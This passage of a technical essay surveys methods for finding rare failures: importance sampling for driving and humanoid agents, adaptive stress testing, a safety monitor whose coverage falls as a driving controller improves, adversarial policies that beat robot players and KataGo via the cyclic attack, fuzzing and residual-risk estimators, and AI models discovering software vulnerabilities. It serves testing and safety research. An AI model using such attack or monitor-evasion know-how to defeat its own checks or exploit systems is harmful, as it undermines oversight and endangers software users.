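Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend and the tester raises their share to 50%. A crash on a hairpin track then counts as 0.01/0.50, or 0.02 of a crash, while a crash on any other track counts as 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. The estimate is right on average even if the tester misjudged the danger of hairpins, as long as every start that can lead to failure could be selected. A poor choice of sampling probabilities makes the estimates vary more.

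The ideal q would contain only failures, in their natural proportions, but Corso and colleagues point out that constructing it would require knowing the failure rate in advance. Uesato and colleagues instead draw a start at random and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of the predictor's score. A start that seems 100 times as dangerous as another is therefore 10 times as likely to be kept. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the estimates that vary least if the scores are correct and the same start can lead to failure in one episode and success in another.

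The researchers measured the true failure rates separately, with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. They then counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. The reduction is smaller than in the search for a single failure because an accurate estimate has to include all the common types of failure.

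Uesato and colleagues conclude that the predictor covered the final agent's failures well, because the estimated failure rates were consistent between repetitions and close to the true rate. If the predictor had given very low scores to some important type of failure, the search would rarely have included that type, and each such failure would have carried a very large weight when it did turn up. The estimates would then have varied widely between repetitions.

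This is convincing for the common types of failure, but less so for the rest. Most repetitions could have missed a type that made up a fifth of all failures and still given an estimate within a factor of three. Importance sampling also did better with narrower intervals, which makes a large omission less likely. But even the 20 million reference episodes would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 100 million.

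The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random tests, 36 never failed, so those tests could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so the latest version was not necessarily the best.

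### The same idea on other tasks

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, repeated the comparison on parking a car, walking with a humanoid body and driving along a track. They trained classifiers on failures from the agents' training and used them in two methods. The first, from Uesato and colleagues, picks the riskiest of many random situations. The second is an evolutionary search that starts from old failures and changes whatever is most critical according to the classifier. The table gives the average number of failures per run. In the first three rows, each run tests 100 situations.

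| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of many random situations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Evolutionary search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The classifiers were not very accurate. The parking classifier had 24% precision and 17% recall, but this was enough to guide a search. On the humanoid, picking the random situation that the classifier rated riskiest was hardly better than random testing. Biagiola and Tonella counted a humanoid situation as a failure only if the agent fell in more than half of ten attempts, so they excluded the occasional falls that made up much of the risk as the earlier study measured it. They also gave the search only five seconds per situation.

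Replay was the best method for parking, but its success depended on how the agent had trained. When Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents under easier conditions, replay found an average of 1 failure in parking, 1 on the humanoid and 2 in driving. A search guided by how close the agents had come to failing in training found 3, 12 and 10, respectively.

Biagiola and Tonella grouped the agents' movements by similarity to see whether the old and new failures were alike. In parking and driving, replay and search produced failures in the same broad groups but in different parts of them. On the humanoid, search also reached groups that replay did not. These results support only a loose resemblance by region. Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both methods.

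### Looking for the likeliest failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It trains an adversary to disturb the system, for example by moving pedestrians or adding sensor noise. At every step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest when the adversary causes a failure through the most likely sequence of disturbances. A failure caused by three gusts of wind that each have a probability of 1 in 50, or 1 in 125,000 together, would bring a higher reward than one caused by a single gust with a probability of 1 in a million.

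This places adaptive stress testing between random testing and worst-case search, which ignores probability. But the most likely failure may not look like a typical random one. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the most likely image error is the one closest to the clean image, not a visibly grainy one. Similarly, a stress test might find a collision caused by one small, badly timed disturbance, whereas random testing would find a similar collision among many irrelevant disturbances.

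Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, applied adaptive stress testing to software that turns an aircraft's flight plan into a detailed path. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Moss changed the reward so that it was also higher for severe failures. In 5,000 episodes each, random testing found 5 failures and adaptive stress testing found 4,394. By Moss's measure, the failures from stress testing were about ten times as likely as the random ones.

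But many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly, so the large total is a poor measure of how many separate faults the software had. Stress testing also found failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical.

It is also weak evidence of how often the software would fail in service. When Moss sampled 5,000 routes from a database of real procedures, none of them failed. The failures were "likely" under a model in which waypoints vary randomly around values that an expert chose. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies of self-driving cars for reporting failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes. A probability model may be infeasible to build when several road users react to one another, according to Du and Driggs-Campbell's *Adaptive Failure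 Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023).

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to steer several vessels into the path of a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The reward encouraged interception but discouraged abrupt turns, to keep the other vessels' behaviour realistic. They report that the adversary can also be made effective against another version of the system, which suggests that the versions share some weaknesses, much as the weak and strong agents did in the earlier experiments.

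Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages and still estimates their probability. A one-in-a-million failure can be split into six stages, each reached by one in ten runs from the stage before. The method needs a graded measure of danger, such as the distance between two cars. Uesato and colleagues did not use subset simulation because they recorded only whether the agent failed. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving cars, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

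*RADIUM* (2024) also starts with likely failures and moves on to rarer, more severe ones, but it repairs the policy as it goes. Each repair changes which failures remain, so the search has to keep adapting. A monitor that stays fixed while the policy improves can't adapt to these changes.

### A better driver and the same monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested how well a fixed monitor copes with a controller that keeps learning. The controller was a neural network that drove a car in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if a collision seemed imminent.

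Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five points in its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. They define the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevented. This corresponds to recall, except that the monitor also has to stop the car in time.

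The table shows the results in normal traffic, with crashes per kilometre. Multiplying the crash rate by the coverage gives the crashes prevented.

| Controller version | Crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented | Crashes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
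| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Between versions 1 and 2, training roughly halved both the crashes that the monitor could prevent and those it could not, so coverage stayed the same. Version 5 had far fewer preventable crashes than version 2, but almost as many unpreventable ones. The controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

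With twice as many other vehicles on the road, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 if neither had the monitor, but 18% more often if both did. Averaged over the four traffic levels, version 5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre, compared with 0.154 for version 2 with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed since version 2 would have predicted about 0.107 for version 5, which is 39% too low.

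These results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues. A strong agent's failures can all lie in regions where weaker agents also failed, so a predictor trained on the weaker agents finds them. But if training removes more of the failures in some of those regions than in others, the mix of failures changes, and a monitor's recall on the old mix no longer applies. Coverage can therefore fall without any new type of failure. Terrosi and colleagues did not compare the crashes in enough detail to tell whether version 5 had also developed new types.

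The experiment used a single series of controllers, and even the best of them crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. The replays also ruled out crashes caused by unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues say the results prove that the effect can occur, but do not claim that it is common in real cars. They recommend testing the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

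The monitor played no part in the controller's training, so the controller had not learned to evade it. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether coverage would fall further if the controller also learned from the monitor's alarms.

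## Game-playing agents against random and trained opponents

The searches that found rare crashes and falls chose only among ordinary starting conditions. In a two-player game, an opponent can keep steering the other player toward failure, because each move changes what that player sees next. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses such games to compare opponents that act at random with opponents trained to make one particular player lose.

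### Simulated robots

The players were simulated robots in four contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and the other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Other researchers had already trained the players for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against current or earlier versions of one another.

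Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it. The opponent had no access to the inside of the victim's network. Its only reward came at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Because the victim no longer learned, it was in effect part of the environment, and an ordinary learning algorithm could find behaviour that beat it. Training the opponent took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. For comparison, they also tested an opponent that took random actions, one that applied no force to its joints, and the normal opponents from self-play.

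In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker won 47% of matches and the trained adversary won 86%. The random and motionless blockers won less than 1%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its matches against the same adversary. Against the normal blocker, the blinded runner lost 78% of its matches, more than it had lost before. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

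Results in the other contests were less one-sided. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than the best normal opponents did. Random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of sumo matches. They won as many as 30% to 50% of matches in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses, so many of those wins may have had little to do with the goalkeeper's behaviour.

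### How unusual each opponent looked

To test whether the victims lose to anything unfamiliar, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside each victim's network over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activity during matches with one normal opponent, then used it to estimate how likely the activity during other matches was. The trained adversary produced the least likely activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more likely. Activity against other normal opponents was almost as likely as against the first, except in humanoid sumo, where it was as unlikely as against the random opponent.

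The random opponent was nearly as unfamiliar to the victims as the adversary was, yet in most contests it almost never won. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims can handle unfamiliar situations unless someone has optimized those situations against them. Testing with random opponents would not have revealed this weakness, even though it put the victims in situations far from those they were trained on.

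A monitor that flags unusual network activity could work better than such a test, because it might catch the trained adversary without having seen any failures. But it would also flag random opponents that the victim beats easily and, in humanoid sumo, unfamiliar competent opponents. Gleave and colleagues did not build such a monitor, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

They also suspected that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe, as image classifiers seem to be when images have more pixels. The adversary did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo, and its joint positions supply fewer of the numbers the victim observes there (15, compared with 24). This is weak evidence, because the four-legged ant is also harder to topple.

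*When Actions Disappear* (2026) supports the idea that the gap between random and trained adversaries widens with the size of the problem. Its adversary removes some of the moves available to an agent trained by self-play. In simplified versions of poker, a trained adversary had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The trained adversary did most of its damage by removing moves at the most important decisions.

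### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were less capable than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

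KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The number of search steps, called visits, determines how strongly it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. They trained their adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then the newest version with increasing amounts of search. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

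The first adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo treated as its own, which stopped those areas from counting under the rules in use. KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway and lost 99.9% of games. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program, but a second one, trained in the same way, found a different weakness. It builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop. Simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find would save KataGo's stones, but KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it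 is too late, often one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Yet the adversary ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server, and a novice on the team beat it.

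Random play exposed one of the two weaknesses, but only in an older version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested simple strategies, including placing stones on random legal points. The older version, playing without search, lost every game to the random player. Once patched against early passing, it no longer lost to that player, which suggests that the random player had exploited the same flaw as the first trained adversary. None of the simple strategies worked well against the newest patched version, which lost every game to the cyclic attack.

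### Why self-play had missed it

KataGo had trained on about 57 million games against itself, while the cyclic adversary needed about one million games to learn to beat it. Such loops are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. Self-play also gives both sides the same blind spot. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a looped group as safe, the copy it plays against makes the same mistake and is unlikely to attack the group. The adversary also reaches the loop through a series of poor moves, which a strong player has little reason to explore. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move.

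David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around the loop without detecting when that information is back where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Testing earlier versions of KataGo was an unreliable way to predict this failure. Attacks that Wang and colleagues' adversary learned against a very early version did not work well on later ones. The finished cyclic attack did not work well on that early version either, because it often made otherwise unnecessary defensive moves that stopped the attack. In contrast, the early failures of the driving and humanoid agents helped to predict their later ones. Those agents faced the same kinds of situation throughout, whereas training steered each Go adversary toward the situations its current victim handled worst.

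### Defences against known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, had started from positions based on the cyclic attack, and Wu later added positions from newer attacks. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly than a convolutional network, which works outwards from neighbouring points.

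The table shows the share of games that the attackers won, with the defender's visits per move in brackets.

| Defended program | Known attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0%, original cyclic attack | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3%, cyclic attack on the December version (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Low single digits, attacks from earlier rounds | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
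| Vision transformer | 2.5%, original cyclic attack (512) | 78% (65,536) |

All the new attacks in the table are cyclic, differing in details such as the size of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. The failures appear to have the same cause, and a person who knows how to beat one attack could almost certainly beat them all. But KataGo's training on some loops did not carry over reliably to others.

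Another new attack, which did not involve loops, led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back but could not, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. After Wu added positions from it to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

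Gleave and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the simulated runner. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to around 10%, but a newly trained adversary won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, so in this case retraining had forced the attacker to find a failure with a different cause.

A low loss rate against a known attack is therefore poor evidence of safety against the next one. The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The original cyclic adversary took 10% as much computation to train as its victim, compared with 26% for the last adversary in the nine-round experiment. Two other adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final defender won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Over the nine rounds,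 however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if someone can reduce the computation needed to find them.

Their tests end with a KataGo network from May 2024, the month Wu began releasing larger, stronger networks. More recent research has looked for attacks that need less computation and for similar weaknesses in other games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per agent, but it again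 suggests that ordinary matches reveal little about how easily an opponent can exploit a player.

### Do failures outside normal play matter?

Normal play rarely reaches these failures, so one could argue that they hardly matter. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer played 1,000 ranked games on a public server and rose to ninth place. It also won two of three games against professionals, losing the third largely because it mishandled a notoriously difficult opening. Those games did not reveal that a trained adversary could beat it 78% of the time.

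An opponent who wants an unusual position can create one with legal moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the adversary's games and then used the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest bot then available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

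Human players could also beat the defended programs. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, using a large loop copied from one of the new adversaries. A more intricate cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo did no real search, and it failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. For that attack, the objection partly holds when the opponent is human.

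KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack. A trained adversary discovered the cyclic attack, but a person could learn it once the adversary's games were available.

The objection is stronger in games where players benefit from cooperating, because an adversary can ruin the result by sabotaging its own score. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an unrestricted adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero. A second method discouraged such sabotage, but its adversary still reduced the score of an agent trained by self-play to 4.6, from 240 with its usual partner. The agent had learned to expect the two players to always move around each other clockwise.

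## Software fuzzing and deliberate bug-hunting

Random play exposed KataGo's passing error but not its failure to recognize loops. Random testing has a better chance of finding failures in ordinary software, because companies have used it there on an enormous scale for years. In fuzzing, testers feed a program millions of random inputs and record the ones that make it crash. Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google had fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

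### How a fuzzer works

A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as a handful of image files for a program that displays images. It then repeats these steps, often thousands of times a second:

1. It picks one of its saved files.
2. It changes the file at random, for example by altering a few bytes or deleting a block.
3. It runs the program on the changed file.
4. If the program crashes, it records the file as a failure.
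5. If the file made the program run code that no earlier file had reached, it saves the file for further changes.

Black-box fuzzers leave out the last step, while coverage-guided fuzzers, such as AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, include it. Some errors corrupt a program's memory without crashing it. To expose these errors, testers also use sanitizers, which insert extra checks into the program (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*).

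Suppose a program crashes whenever a file begins with four particular characters, each with 256 possible values. A black-box fuzzer that draws all four at random needs 256⁴ attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. If the program checks the characters one at a time, each correct character makes it run new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer saves the file and makes further changes to it. A change that replaces one of the four characters at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next one right. If the fuzzer always works on the file it saved most recently, it needs about 4,100 attempts on average.

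Coverage guidance is therefore a form of optimization, but it optimizes for reaching new code, not for failure. The fuzzer does not reward a file that almost causes a crash unless the file also reaches new code or, in AFL and LibFuzzer, runs the same code a noticeably different number of times. Böhme and Falk explain that fuzzers reward coverage because they cannot find a bug in code they never run. But running the code may not be enough to trigger the bug, so coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs.

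### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk studied how much additional computing power helps. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they rescaled the run times, so that a bug found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so finding bugs in practice would take more computing power than estimated.

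Adding machines made fuzzing find the same bugs much faster. On a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines added only a roughly constant number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then increases the number to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

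The reason is that rare bugs greatly outnumber common ones. Finding a bug that occurs in a fraction p of inputs takes about 1/p attempts on average, as with rare crashes in simulation. Suppose a program has one bug that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, another in 1 of every 2,000, another in 1 of every 4,000, and so on. Testing a million inputs would find about 11 of these bugs, two million about 12, and four million about 13.

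The rule fails if only one bug is left or if all bugs are equally likely. Böhme and Falk infer that real bugs have widely varying probabilities mainly because their results resemble simulations based on that assumption. Some programs also departed from the pattern. For the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did in the same time. For the library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly started rising faster, and when Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months, they found two phases of steady growth. A fuzzer that seems to have stopped finding anything new may therefore be about to reach a new part of the program.

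The rule also describes a single fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher whom Böhme and Falk consulted, pointed out that better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

### Estimating what remains

Testers need to know when they can stop. The Good-Turing estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, uses the items that have appeared exactly once to estimate how much is still unseen:

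Û = V₁/n,

where V₁ is the number of items seen once and n is the number of inputs tried. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 50 branches in the program's code have each appeared in exactly one of them. The estimate is 50/1,000,000, so the next input should reach 0.00005 new branches on average. If new branches always appear singly, the chance that the next input shows something new is 1 in 20,000.

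This works because we can treat one of the million inputs, chosen at random, as the next one. Its new branches would be those that appear in no other input, which are the branches seen once.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator to campaigns that have found no vulnerability. Applied to the bugs themselves, the formula would give zero, so testers count branches or other pieces of code instead. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the reasoning as a chain of upper limits:

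chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new items.

Under the first limit, an unseen bug counts as new even if it lies in code that has already run. A tester who records only which branches have run gets no warning of such a bug. With a black-box fuzzer, the estimate still tends to be far too high, because the fuzzer reaches new code much more often than it finds new bugs.

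A single input can also reveal many new items at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, four items have appeared only once after 99 inputs, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th input enters an unexplored part of the program and raises the number of such items to 1,021. This raises the estimate to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one item seen only once. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03. In tests with real crashes in Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, the average error was about 1,100 times the true risk with Good-Turing and 53 times with their method.

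Coverage guidance can cause the opposite error. Good-Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a guided fuzzer changes the distribution whenever it saves a file. In the four-character example, changing one character cannot cause the crash at first. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with the first three characters right, changing one character of that file has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the crash. The earlier inputs still count towards n, although the crash was much less likely when the fuzzer generated them.

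Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided fuzzing, so an engineer who relies on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, adds that under realistic assumptions the bias shrinks as the campaign continues.

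Correcting it has proved difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators for guided fuzzing on eight programs for 24 hours each. One typically underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600. The other two typically overestimated it by factors of about 70 and 33, which wastes computing time but does not create false confidence.

### Why the estimate does not cover attackers

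Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer generates. Suppose a program crashes when eight bytes have particular values, and it compares all eight at once, so a partial match leads to no new code. Random bytes match once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, so a fuzzer making a million attempts a second would need about 585,000 years on average. The risk from the next random input is negligible, but an attacker who reads the program can see which eight bytes to use and crash it on the first attempt.

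The Good-Turing estimate therefore does not bound what an attacker will find. It does not even bound what a different fuzzer will find, because that fuzzer may be much more likely to trigger the same bug.

### Flaws that survived fuzzing

AI models have recently become effective at directed searches for software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to search widely used programs. The model first ranks a program's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then each examine one file, form hypotheses about possible flaws and run the program to test them. A final copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

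One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. Researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that they have written entire papers about how to do it. The flaw had existed in its exploitable form since 2010, and according to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The flaw appears only when a counter goes thousands of times higher than it does in ordinary video. A slightly higher count mostly runs the same code, so coverage feedback probably did little to guide fuzzers toward higher counts. Human reviewers had missed the flaw too, so a deliberate search does not guarantee success. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack.

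Fuzzers had rarely run the faulty line in OpenSC, a set of smart card tools. Anthropic attributes this to the many conditions that must hold before the program reaches it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found the flaw by working out which parts of the code deserved attention. More fuzzing might eventually have reached the line, whereas in FFmpeg, running the faulty line more often had not helped.

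A flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, is more like the one in FFmpeg. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's view that even tests covering every line and branch could miss it. Finding it required understanding how GIF's compression method works. This explains why high coverage doesn't ensure that tests find the flaw, but it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone had fuzzed the library.

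The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combines two mistakes. The first is usually harmless, and the second seems impossible to trigger, but an attacker can trigger it by sending a value that genuine network traffic never contains. Random changes to ordinary traffic would seldom produce the right combination, but in describing this flaw, Carlini and colleagues don't say whether anyone had fuzzed the code.

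The evidence about fuzzing is weaker still for PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, cites a BBC journalist's account that gives people more of the credit. In that account, researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until they used OpenAI's models. This history doesn't establish whether fuzzers had exercised the code.

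Companies choose which discoveries to publicize, so a broader test is more informative. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100 and the third in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Years of fuzzing had evidently missed many failures that a different kind of search could find.

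These results do not show that fuzzing and directed search always find different bugs. Developers fix the bugs that fuzzers find, so those that remain are mostly hard to find by fuzzing. In untested software, the two methods might find many of the same bugs. A fair comparison would run both on such a program with equal budgets.

Directed search also depends partly on chance. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The attempt that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. The attempts also produced several dozen other findings. This fits the Alignment Research Center's view of a red team as a process that samples from its own distribution.

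A tester could apply Good-Turing to the model's attempts by dividing the number of bugs that only one attempt found by the number of attempts. The result would hold only for that model with those instructions. Carlini and colleagues gave the agents different files so that they would not keep finding the same bug, which removes many of the repeats that the estimate relies on.

Fuzzing and directed search have more in common in how their bugs are detected. Carlini and colleagues describe mostly memory errors, which they confirmed with Address Sanitizer, a tool also used to detect memory errors during fuzzing. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser were real. The sanitizer checks for the forbidden memory access itself, so it works whether the input came from a random change or from careful reasoning, as long as that input triggers the error.

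Opus 4.6's method also suggests that some old and new bugs share a cause. According to eSecurity Planet, the model studied earlier fixes to Ghostscript, a program that processes printable documents, and found similar code that still had the same problem. Uesato and colleagues' predictor likewise used known failures to find new ones.

### Planted bugs as a test of fuzzers

Nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains, so it is hard to measure what share of them a fuzzer finds. Researchers therefore plant artificial bugs to compare fuzzers, and others plant them to train bug detectors. *LAVA*, by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), automated this planting. The system runs a program on a valid file, tracks how the program uses each byte, and looks for bytes that have little effect on what the program does. It then inserts code that makes an invalid memory access when four of those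 bytes have a particular value.

Each planted bug has a known location and triggering input, but many of them require the same skill from a fuzzer, matching a four-byte number. *REDQUEEN* (2019) introduced a fuzzer that is good at such matches, and it found more bugs in LAVA's standard set of test programs than the set's designers had listed. It also found new bugs in real software, so the skill is useful. But a perfect score on planted bugs does not mean that a fuzzer finds every kind of bug.

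Bundt, Fasano and colleagues compared planted and real bugs in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021). They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs that contained planted bugs and 50 known real bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found differing numbers of planted bugs, but none found a real one, so the experiment could not test whether the ranking on planted bugs also held for real bugs.

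Location may explain the difference, because planted bugs tended to be closer than real bugs to the main path that fuzzers follow through a program. LAVA chooses where to plant bugs by running the program on valid files, so it places them in code that ordinary inputs reach. Bugs planted by newer methods were harder to find, but still significantly easier to find than real ones.

*Magma* (2020) instead takes real bugs that developers had fixed and puts them back into recent versions of the programs. This makes the test more realistic, but it can include only bugs that somebody has already found.

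## Language models under repeated sampling and automated red-teaming

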